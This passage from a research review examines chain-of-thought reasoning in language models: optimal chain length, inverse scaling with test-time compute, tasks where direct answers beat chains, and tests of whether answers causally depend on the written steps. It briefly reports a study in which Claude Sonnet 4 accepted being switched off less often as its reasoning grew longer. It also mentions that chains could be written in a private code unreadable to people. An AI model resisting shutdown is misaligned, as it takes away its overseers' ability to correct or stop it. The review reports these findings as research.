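| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 18.5 |

The error is lowest when each step has e^(d/2) options, or about 7 in this case. Splitting the task further adds more chances of error than it removes. For a task with only ten possible answers, even two steps are worse than one.

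The best number of options depends heavily on d. At d = 20 it is about 22,000, and splitting a choice in two helps only if there are more than a million possible answers. The theory also assumes that only one chain leads to each answer, and it compares limits on the error rather than the error itself. Nadgir and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B predicted the next token in worked solutions to GSM8K problems with more certainty than it predicted the answer directly. This finding fits the idea that a chain breaks a hard choice into easier ones, but it doesn't show whether a best length exists.

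### Best lengths in language models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Is Less* that language models' accuracy typically rises with the number of reasoning steps and then falls. They draw on observations of real models, controlled experiments and theory, and advise developers to adjust the length of the reasoning to the task's difficulty and the model's ability. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also finds a "critical length" at which accuracy peaks, across ten tasks that require explicit logic or keeping track of a changing state.

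The chain lengths that models settle on in training suggest the same. In experiments for *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B learned to write longer chains on harder sets of problems. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, the stronger models settled on shorter chains. The paper attributes this to overfitting, which it considers more likely in larger models. A simpler explanation is that a stronger model can do more in each step, so it needs fewer steps. However, the length a model settles on is not necessarily the one that gives the highest accuracy.

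A chain can be shortened only so far before the model starts to fail. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compares many prompts that ask for brevity in different ways. For each question, a model tended to succeed only if its chain exceeded a certain number of tokens, and length mattered much more than the style of abbreviation. This threshold is a measured counterpart to the minimum lengths in the theorems, but it describes what a particular model needs, not what the task requires of every model.

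Limiting the number of tokens can make longer reasoning look more helpful than it is. One popular method controls length by cutting a chain off at a maximum, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Guojun Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the apparent benefit of longer chains came largely from the cut-off. A low maximum stops the model before it has finished, so raising the maximum improves accuracy, but never beyond what the model would have achieved without the limit. By contrast, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did surpass their earlier peak accuracy as training lengthened their chains.

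### Long chains as a sign of trouble

Accuracy can fall with chain length even when longer chains help, because a model may use them for harder questions. Suppose a model answers easy questions with short chains and gets 95% right. It answers hard questions with long chains and gets 50% right, but would get only 30% right with short ones. Its long chains are then right about half as often as its short ones, even though the extra length improved its accuracy on the hard questions.

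Javanmard and colleagues' test on a language model has this problem. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, one on greatest common divisors and the other on the roots of polynomials, and tested both on greatest common divisors:

| Model | Accuracy with chains under 1,000 characters | Accuracy with chains of 1,000 to 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30% | 27% |
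| Trained on common divisors | 75% | 38% |
| Trained on polynomial roots | 29% | 21% |

The table from Javanmard and colleagues shows that training on polynomials did not help with common divisors. They also conclude that longer reasoning harms a model trained on the wrong skill, but the table does not show that a shorter chain would have given more correct answers. Each model chose its own chain lengths, so the columns contain different questions, and they note that the questions with longer chains are generally harder. Even the model with the right training did much worse on those questions.

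Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, compared several answers to the same question to remove the effect of differences between questions. They used two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights and drew ten answers to each question from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of harder mathematical problems. Across questions, length was strongly linked to error. On MATH, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. Within questions, the link was weaker but still visible. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question by length, accuracy was highest for the shortest, second shortest or fourth shortest answers, depending on the model and the test.

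Su and colleagues also found that, among questions the models could solve, both generally wrote more on the harder ones. This pattern did not hold for questions they always got wrong, where they sometimes wrote less on the hardest ones. The researchers call this underthinking.

The limit of 8,000 tokens per answer affects these results, because a model that reaches it before answering is marked wrong. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) avoids this by excluding unfinished chains. For each question, it compares the shortest and longest of several chains with one picked at random. On mathematical tests, picking the shortest raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model, while picking the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

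Even this comparison does not show that the extra length caused the errors. If a model makes an early mistake and then reaches a contradiction, it may generate thousands of tokens searching for the mistake, which then causes both the long chain and the wrong answer. Picking the shortest chain is still useful, because it works whether length causes the errors or is only a sign of them.

Su and colleagues also changed the length directly by training the models to prefer the shorter of two answers, whether or not it was correct. The average length fell by 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated but did not drop much. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, although correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter. Removing the extra tokens did not clearly raise accuracy, so many of them were probably unnecessary rather than seriously harmful.

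### Asking models to reason for longer

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that longer reasoning can cause errors. The researchers designed tasks on which longer reasoning might do harm and tested nine reasoning models in two ways. In one, they set a reasoning budget with phrases such as "think harder" and, for most models, a number of tokens. In the other, they drew five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length.

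One task starts with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Another task uses logic-grid puzzles, or zebra puzzles, in which the model matches people with their properties from a list of clues.

| Task | Researchers set the budget | Models chose the length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, while DeepSeek-R1 shows no comparable fall | Claude Opus 4 falls by a similar amount, and DeepSeek-R1 falls from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
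| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to about 80%, while o3 improves | Claude Opus 4 falls by less, and o3 gives mixed results |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude Opus 4 improves, gets worse and then recovers | Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all get worse |

Difficulty does not easily explain Claude Opus 4's results on the counting tasks, because the questions were the same at every reasoning budget and the model answered nearly all of them correctly without reasoning. Its chains include the simple answer as a possibility, then return to the irrelevant details. However, asking the model to "think harder" may also suggest that the question is difficult.

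DeepSeek-R1's large fall in the first task appears only in the column where it chooses the length itself. Gema and colleagues think that models are more prone to overthinking when nobody controls their budget. But the results also fit the idea that long chains are often a sign that something has already gone wrong. In the zebra puzzles, the longest chains contained a lot of second-guessing and attempts to resolve contradictions, as one would expect after an early mistake.

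Familiar wording can also mislead a model. In one variant, Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes. For example, a description of a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday might be followed by the question of how many rooms there are. The models often recognised the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, adding irrelevant material raised o3's accuracy, apparently because it made the paradox harder to recognise.

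In a third kind of task, models predicted students' grades from real data about their lives, in which hours of study was the best predictor. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning budget grew, and its predictions became less accurate. Other models gave mixed results. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their grades, the loss of accuracy largely disappeared, because the models could compare the new student with similar ones.

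These tasks show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not that it usually does. Gema and colleagues built them to show this harm after finding that accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. Su and colleagues found a decline on GSM8K, but they used much smaller models, limited the length of the answers and let the models decide how much to write. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects in newer models is uncertain.

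Longer reasoning can also change answers that are neither right nor wrong. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 how it felt about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% as the reasoning budget grew. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it hardly changed. Most of their other safety tests showed no clear trend.

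## Tasks on which direct answers are as good or better

On many tasks a model does just as well without chain of thought, and on some it does better. Chains help most with explicit calculation and make little difference to most questions about everyday knowledge. When a model has to guess an unstated rule from input–output pairs, asking it to reason first has usually lowered its accuracy, at least in models not trained to write long chains.

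### Gains on calculation and elsewhere

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Average accuracy across these three groups rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. On all other tasks, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

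Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if people agree on a natural formal system for solving it, as they do for 12 × 4. A question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day is not symbolic by this definition, although someone could in principle simulate the physics.

The researchers also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Many models write out steps unless told not to, so they checked that the direct prompts produced an answer near the start of the response. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on the harder MATH problems, but it made little or no difference on tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not change which tasks benefited.

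MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, contains both kinds of question. As much as 95% of the gain from chains on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. This is good evidence that the gain comes from calculation, but it doesn't give developers a simple rule for deciding when to ask for a chain, because the equals sign may appear only in the response. The test therefore depends partly on how the model answered.

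Chains do sometimes help outside mathematics and logic. Across the 14 models and 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain under a strict threshold. Of the 59, 26 came from MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, where mathematical questions account for most of the gain. But 10 of the 14 models improved on StrategyQA, whose questions are designed to need several steps, and 6 improved on MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries.

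Chain-of-thought takes more computation than answering directly, so small gains may not justify using it. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would let direct answering use the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues divided problem solving into planning and execution to find out why chain of thought helps with calculation. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says that 48 people were present, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution is calculating the answer, 40.

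In the experiment, models first wrote a plan as a Python program or, for logic problems, as formal statements. They then either answered directly or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, the researchers passed the plan to a Python interpreter or an automatic theorem prover.

On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan, especially in mathematics, and only a small part came from writing a plan and then answering immediately. The outside program did better still in most cases. Chains therefore help mainly because they let the model carry out operations one at a time and keep track of the results, which ordinary software does more reliably. This agrees with the Tower of Hanoi tests, where models made mistakes in carrying out the method even when they had been given it.

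It also suggests why a question with several steps may gain little from chain-of-thought reasoning. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the model must recall when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, but comparing the two dates takes almost no work.

The models wrote out the plan, so even those that answered immediately afterward had produced some intermediate steps. The experiment does not show that models can plan without writing, or that planning is easy.

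### Serial depth in ordinary benchmarks

Circuit theory suggests a more general explanation, which is that chains help when a task has more sequential steps than one forward pass can carry out. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Tughanbulut Kurtulush tested this idea on five common benchmarks. Direct answers had a limit of 32 tokens on most of them, while chains could run to 2,048. The table shows how many percentage points a chain added:

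| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, word problems | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU, exam questions | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Comparing problems within the same benchmark gives the best evidence for the role of depth. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B correctly answered 54% of GSM8K problems with one calculation step. Accuracy was about the same for two or three steps, then fell to 18% for four to six and 7% for seven or more. With a chain, it stayed above 91% throughout. Accuracy with a chain should have fallen too if the longer problems were harder in every way.

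Memorized answers do not explain the difference either. Kurtulush repeated the test on a version of GSM8K with the names and numbers changed, and chain-of-thought reasoning still raised every model's score by 60 to 65 points.

The theoretical claims are much weaker than these measurements. Kurtulush took the hypotheses from Chen, Peng and Wu's composition theorem. By Kurtulush's own calculation, the theorem would apply to Qwen2.5-7B only if the prompt's token count had more than 10³⁴ digits.

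Kurtulush also classes GSM8K and MATH as P-complete, which would put them among the hardest tasks that a program can solve in polynomial time. But complexity classes describe tasks whose inputs can grow without limit, and a GSM8K problem takes only two to eight steps. Basic arithmetic operations are in TC0, and a fixed number of them in a row still needs only constant depth. A shallow circuit could therefore do the arithmetic in these problems, so the low direct scores reflect what these models learned rather than a limit set by the task. He and colleagues also found that models needed a chain for rotations, even when a parallel shortcut existed.

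Kurtulush labels ARC-Challenge a parity task and says that the known difficulty of parity for transformers fits their high direct scores on it. This is contradictory, because direct scores would be low if the questions required a computation that a single pass cannot do. A language model used to check the labels agreed with the parity label for only 1.5% of the questions.

The HumanEval evidence has a different fault. The paper reports that direct accuracy falls with depth there too, but its accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B average about 16%, which matches a figure Kurtulush withdrew because of a scoring error. The corrected figure is 62.2%. Even the corrected scores look odd, since the 7B model beats the 32B model by 12 points when both write code directly. The smaller model's 28.7-point loss may be real, but Kurtulush doesn't explain it, and direct answers on this benchmark could be up to 256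 tokens long.

On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, chains of thought are mostly unnecessary rather than harmful, though direct scores of up to 95% leave little room to detect a gain. Kurtulush had expected chains to lower accuracy on these benchmarks, and the first draft reported that they did, but the loss disappeared once a scoring error was corrected. The scoring program had taken the first capital letter standing alone as the answer, so when a chain discussed the options in order, the program recorded "A" regardless of the model's final choice.

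### Rules that the prompt does not state

Consistent losses appear when a model has to work out a rule from examples. In one task that Zheng and colleagues used, the prompt shows that

[43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22], and
[20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73].

The rule is to keep everything after the first zero, and the model must apply it to a new list. Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on nine datasets of this general kind, with 8,594 questions in all. The table gives average accuracy across the models:

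| Dataset | What the rule does | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transforms a grid of symbols | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| MiniARC | The same, on small grids | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| 1D-ARC | The same, on a single row | 41.3 | 34.9 |
| RAVEN | Completes a pattern of symbols | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| List Function | Transforms a list of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 |
| SCAN | Turns commands into actions | 62.8 | 60.0 |
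| MiniSCAN | Turns invented words into others | 20.9 | 17.2 |
| COGS | Turns sentences into a formal notation | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| SALT | Turns English into an artificial language | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Direct answers scored an average of 5.10 percentage points higher than chain-of-thought answers. Zheng and colleagues also report this as a 20.42% relative improvement over the average chain-of-thought score of about 25%. The advantage was larger on symbols than on text.

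Direct answering beat chain-of-thought in 126 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset tested. The count excludes two models on ARC because their context windows were too short for the test. Among the exceptions, chain-of-thought raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 3.4 points on List Function and GPT-4o-mini's by 6.4 on SCAN. But it hurt even a large model like GPT-4o, which lost 15.2 points on MiniSCAN.

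More elaborate prompts did worse than a plain request to reason. ReAct, which has the model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, scored 8.02 points below direct answering. A prompt based on Tree of Thoughts, in which the model imagines three experts discussing the problem, scored 9.64 points below. Zheng and colleagues ran both as single prompts, without the repeated calls and outside tools that such methods can use, so they did not test the full versions.

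On COGS and List Function, the advantage of direct answering over chain-of-thought grew as the number of demonstrations increased from 3 to 15. One might expect the extra examples to help chain-of-thought most, because they make the rule easier to identify.

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), an earlier study, found a weaker version of the same pattern, with no overall gain from chain-of-thought prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small open model. All three did worse with these prompts on a multiple-choice version of RAVEN written as text, but GPT-3.5 did better with them when the models had to write the answer themselves.

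### Text between the examples and the answer

Zheng and colleagues first considered whether the chain lowers accuracy by putting several hundred tokens between the demonstrations and the answer. If models continue a pattern best when its examples are near, any long text in that place should lower accuracy.

To test this, they asked six models to write irrelevant text before answering. In one version, the models recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, at about 150 tokens each. In the other, the models counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. The longest texts were about 1,200 tokens, while an ordinary chain of thought in these tests was 150 to 500.

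Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text grew longer. The exception was the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400. Asking for a sonnet might itself distract a model, but this doesn't explain why eight sonnets were worse than one. Any benefit from these filler tokens was too small to make up for the harm.

However, position cannot be the whole cause. On MiniARC and COGS, models did better when they answered after a sonnet or a countdown than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer than a typical chain of reasoning. The content of the reasoning must therefore have hurt their performance too.

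In a second experiment, the researchers removed any final answers from the chains and placed the chains before the demonstrations. The model then answered directly, with the reasoning still in its prompt but no longer between the examples and the answer. Accuracy was well above that of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting but below that of direct answering without the chains.

Zheng and colleagues take the improvement as further evidence that distance matters. But the experiment both brought the demonstrations closer to the answer and moved the reasoning further away from it. If the reasoning was wrong, the model may have improved just because it attended less to that reasoning. The test with irrelevant text separates these two explanations better.

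### Finding a rule and applying it

The model must first find the rule and then apply it, and the content of its chain can go wrong at either step. Zheng and colleagues tested the steps separately on List Function and MiniSCAN. To test rule-finding, they showed six models the demonstrations and asked for the rule. To test application, they gave the models the correct rule and a new input.

On List Function, the models stated each rule as a Python function, and the researchers ran each function on all available inputs. On MiniSCAN, the models described the rules in words, and another language model judged the descriptions. Its verdicts matched those of human judges 97% of the time.

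On both datasets, models were better at applying a given rule than at finding it. Arithmetic is almost the reverse, because the model has usually learned the method and gains from writing out the steps. When a model hasn't found the rule, its chain of thought can apply a wrong rule without making any mistakes in the steps.

When finding the rule and applying it were tested separately on List Function, models succeeded at both on about the same share of questions as they answered correctly with chain-of-thought, as one would expect if the chain simply combined the two steps. On MiniSCAN, models succeeded at both steps on only 5.32% of questions, but their chain-of-thought accuracy was 16.65%. At least two thirds of their correct chain-of-thought answers therefore came from questions where they had failed at least one step when tested separately.

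One List Function transcript shows how this can happen. The input was

[18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93],

and the rule was again to keep everything after the first zero. Llama-3.1-405B described a different rule, which compared neighbouring numbers, and wrote it as a function. Run on the input, that function returns [89, 21, 53, 40]. The model nevertheless gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93].

### The explicit–implicit account

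Zheng and colleagues explain these results by two processes that operate together. In the explicit process, the model states a rule in the chain and follows it. In the implicit process, it recognises the pattern in the examples and continues it without stating a rule. They argue that the explicit process is weak and adds errors, while the implicit process is strong but works less well when a chain separates the examples from the answer. Direct answering avoids both problems because it has no chain and relies only on the implicit process.

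To measure how much each process contributes, they looked at questions that models had answered correctly with a chain of thought. They counted the implicit process as successful if the model's direct answer was also right, and the explicit process as successful if the model had found the right rule. The implicit process succeeded alone 7.5 times as often as the explicit process did on List Function, and 3.6 times as often on MiniSCAN.

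These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that, among the questions a model answers correctly with a chain, its direct answer is right on 70% and its stated rule is right on 25%, independently of each other. Then the direct answer is right and the rule wrong on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of these questions, and the reverse is true on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. The ratio is 7, even though the calculation assumes nothing about what produced the chain's answer. A high ratio may just mean that getting an answer is easier than stating a rule.

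A model can also state a wrong rule and answer correctly for ordinary reasons. A MiniSCAN question may depend on only some of the rules, so a model can get one rule wrong and still answer that question correctly. In the experiments, the model stated its rule in response to a separate prompt, and it may have followed a different one when it answered. The Llama transcript is more convincing than the ratios because the faulty function and the correct answer appear in the same response.

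The Bayesian theory of Hu and colleagues suggests another reason why stating a rule can do harm. In that theory, a direct answer averages over all possible rules, but a chain that states a rule has to choose one. Suppose the demonstrations leave four rules possible, one with a probability of 40% and three with 20% each. On the new input, the three less likely rules give the same output and the most likely rule gives a different one. Averaging over the rules gives the shared output a probability of 60%. A model that writes down the most likely rule and follows it will give the other output, which is right only 40% of the time.

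The difference arises because the model takes the most probable choice at each stage instead of sampling one. Zheng and colleagues had their models pick the most probable token every time.

This explanation cannot be complete either. More demonstrations should leave fewer possible rules, so stating one should do less harm, but the gap between direct answers and chains widened. Something else must have kept the extra examples from helping the chains as much as they helped the direct answers.

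The response format may also have affected the results. Both prompts asked for JSON, a data format made up of labelled fields. Models answering directly filled in only an answer field, while models using chain-of-thought first had to write their reasoning in a separate field. The experiments do not show how the models would have done if they could reason in ordinary text.

### Reasoning models on the same tasks

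Models may lose accuracy because they are bad at finding rules, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that even long reasoning chains do not fully overcome this problem. They tested three reasoning models, which are trained to propose and check rules, on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. On average, QwQ-32B scored 13.5%, o1-mini 18.7% and DeepSeek-R1 26.8%. Four ordinary models that answered directly scored between 22.5% and 28.4% while generating about one-fortieth as many tokens.

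Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in much more than whether they write a chain. QwQ-32B, for instance, is less than half the size of Qwen2.5-72B, the ordinary model from the same developer. The closest match is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which have the same developer and the same number of weights. The detailed results also show what happened when DeepSeek-V3 received a prompt to reason:

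| Accuracy (%) | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 27.52 | 30.80 | 21.05 | 26.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted chain | 15.44 | 14.00 | 8.98 | 12.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, long chain | 28.86 | 24.00 | 27.56 | 26.81 |

Chain-of-thought prompting cut the average score by more than half, but the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had almost the same average as direct answering because it scored 6.5 points higher on RAVEN and 6.8 points lower on COGS. On MiniARC, the difference was two puzzles out of 149.

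This counts against the idea that chains of thought are bad for such tasks in general. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more text than DeepSeek-V3, so it should have done much worse if distance between the examples and the answer always did serious harm. Either R1 was better at finding rules or its training made it less sensitive to that distance, but the scores do not show which.

The finding that chains of thought lower accuracy on ARC puzzles applies to models of 2024 and early 2025 that were prompted to reason, and it should not be extended to current reasoning systems. The best score for direct answers that Zheng and colleagues measured on ARC was 17.25%, by Gemini 1.5 Pro. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had verified scores of about 98% for reasoning systems on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1.

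The ARC scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from the chains, because newer systems also differ from older ones in size, training data and much else. Measuring the chains' effect would require testing the same system with direct answers, and the scores include no such test. The chains very likely help a lot, given how poor direct answers used to be.

Testing direct answers is harder with reasoning models. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), these models may still reason when instructed to answer directly, and some keep reasoning even after being given the correct answer. On trivial problems, they can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for very little gain. A low "direct" score might therefore result from a failed attempt to suppress the chain of thought, so researchers need to check the model's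 output.

### Intuition and deliberation

People also do some things better without thinking them through, so one might compare a direct answer to human intuition and a chain of thought to deliberation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tests this comparison with cognitive reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

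Chain-of-thought reasoning helped ChatGPT models avoid such traps, as deliberation helps people. But the models still solved the great majority of the problems when told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. The study describes this as well-developed intuition.

The comparison with people fails here because a model can do work in a single forward pass that a person would need to do deliberately. In Kurtulush's test, for example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 40% of the GSM8K problems directly, although they take several calculations. A model therefore shouldn't necessarily answer directly on tasks where people should trust their first impression, and each model has to be tested to find out whether it should.

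The more recent *BrainBench* (2026) found mixed results even within everyday reasoning. It compares answers to commonsense questions with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Extended thinking helped on questions about what someone means in a social situation, where the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on some questions about simple physics and on some that depend on which part of a sentence a word applies to. The proposed explanation is that the model's first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning led it to a wrong one.

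Theory-of-mind questions ask what another person knows or believes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models failed more often on these questions when they reasoned for longer. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, so the extra length probably caused some of the failures, though harder questions may also have led to both longer reasoning and more failures. Moderate amounts of reasoning worked best.

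The same study found that on multiple-choice questions, the models often started from the options and tried to justify one, instead of working out the answer from the story. When the researchers made the models reason first and then compare the result with the options, wrong options misled them less often.

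## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

When a model answers just as well without a chain of thought, the chain it writes may not influence its answer. An answer *causally depends* on its chain if changing or removing the chain would change the answer. To test this, researchers edit a chain the model has written and have the model answer from the edited version.

Whether the answer depends on the chain is a separate question from whether the chain is correct, readable or honest. Suppose a model tracking the parity of 11000 makes a mistake at the third bit, writes 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and answers 1 because the last step is 1. The answer depends on the chain even though the chain is wrong. An answer can also be independent of a correct chain, for example if the model has memorised the parity. A chain written in a private code could be essential to the answer but unreadable to people. A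 model can use every step it wrote but leave out something else that influenced its answer, and detecting that omission requires other tests.

### Truncated, corrupted and paraphrased chains

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They edited its chains in four ways:

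- *Truncation.* The model answers after only the first few sentences of its chain.
- *Added mistakes.* Another model puts an error into one sentence, and the original model continues the chain from there.
- *Paraphrase.* Another model rewords the beginning of the chain, and the original model continues.
- *Filler.* Dots replace the whole chain.

The model's answer to one question depended on its written chain. In the question, 30% of the people in an invented country own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its chain to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

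The scores below show how often an edit changed the answer, averaged over the points in the chain where the researchers could make the edit. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Truncation score | Added-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA, logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
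| HellaSwag, text completion | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Answers can depend on a chain of thought without being more accurate. On LogiQA, chains changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so they must have introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

Filler did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing lowered it on almost no benchmark, so the gain from chains came neither from extra computation alone nor from information hidden in the exact wording. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after a chain more often than the 175-billion model did. In a separate test on addition, larger models depended less on the chain, as did models given easier sums. This is expected if a model relies less on its chain when it can already answer without one.

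An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. A model that continues a chain after an added mistake may correct it, so it could reach the original answer while still using every step. Lanham and colleagues also stress that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

These tests measure one model's behavior, while three theorems by He and colleagues show what must happen on serial tasks, however the model was trained. All three rest on the fact that the task's ceiling also limits any procedure with a constant number of shallow stages.

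**Necessity** is the limit on filler tokens described earlier. It covers every kind of erasing, which means replacing the chain with text that a shallow procedure can produce from the question alone. Accuracy after erasing cannot exceed the ceiling. The proof has three steps:

1. The model may run thousands of passes to write its chain, but erasing throws the result away. The answer then depends only on the question and the replacement text.
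2. A procedure that never wrote the chain would therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities. It only has to produce the replacement and run one forward pass.
3. Both of these stages are shallow, so together they form a shallow circuit.

Erasing the written steps lowers accuracy by at least the original accuracy minus the ceiling on accuracy without them. In the A₅ word problem, where that ceiling is 1/60 for long random lists, a model that solves 80% of them must lose at least 78 percentage points.

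**Depth** asks whether a shallow procedure could imitate the model's chains. For each question, compare the probabilities of different chains under the imitator and under the model. The total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of chains. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never write the same chain. Let η be this distance averaged over questions. The theorem states that

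accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

To prove it, let h(c) be the probability that the model answers correctly after reading the chain c. Because h lies between 0 and 1, replacing the real chains with imitated ones changes the average of h by at most the total variation distance, so accuracy with imitated chains is at least the original accuracy minus η. This replacement is a form of erasing, so by Necessity the resulting accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. Combining these bounds gives the inequality.

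For a model that solves A₅ perfectly, η must be at least 59/60. Some parts of the chain may still be easy to write, because the distance compares whole chains and counts two as different even if they differ in a single token. An imitator could reproduce all the stock phrases, and even 99% of the tokens, and still have an η close to 1. He et al. prove that the bound still applies after removing any part of the chain that a shallow procedure could fill in from the question and the remaining text.

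The remaining steps must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input length. For A₅, He et al. conjecture that the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to n/log n.

**Locality** concerns the finished chain. The model produces its answer from the question and the chain in one forward pass, which is a shallow circuit, so some shallow circuit can read off the answer at least as accurately as the model does. This proves locality, and the same argument works for answers of several tokens if the number of tokens stays constant. Any serial work that lets the model exceed the ceiling must therefore already be in the chain.

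A model that grades another model's reasoning in a single pass can check a chain of running products, because it can check each entry against the one before it, all at once. If the chain gives only the final product, the grader would have to solve the problem itself, which no shallow circuit can do reliably on A₅ if TC0 ≠ NC1.

### Erased chains in small transformers

He and colleagues took the small transformers that had solved the A₅ word problem perfectly and replaced their chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Other models were trained on chains and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They solved 71% to 80% of lists of 32 elements with their chains, but their accuracy also fell to chance without them.

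Erasing the chain also reduced accuracy to chance on Z₆₀ and parity, although small transformers trained to answer in one pass had solved both tasks. The theorem does not imply this drop, because both tasks have an accuracy ceiling of 1. A large loss after erasing may therefore simply mean that the model never learned to answer without its chain.

Shuffling is even harder to interpret. He and colleagues built two models by hand that write the same chain for A₅: the running products followed by many copies of the final product. One model answers with the most frequent element in the chain. The other first checks that the chain has the proper form and gives a fixed answer if it does not. Both are always right on their own chains. When the tokens are shuffled, the first is still always right, but the second drops to chance accuracy. The shuffled chains contain the same information in both cases,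 so the difference comes entirely from how the models use them.

| Edit | If accuracy survives | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | The model can answer these questions without its chain | This model needed the content of its chain, or the replacement confused it |
| Truncation | The part that remains is enough to determine the answer | The model could not finish the work in one pass |
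| Shuffling | The answer is readable without the original order | The model may simply be unable to read the shuffled text |

### Erased and shuffled chains on mathematical benchmarks

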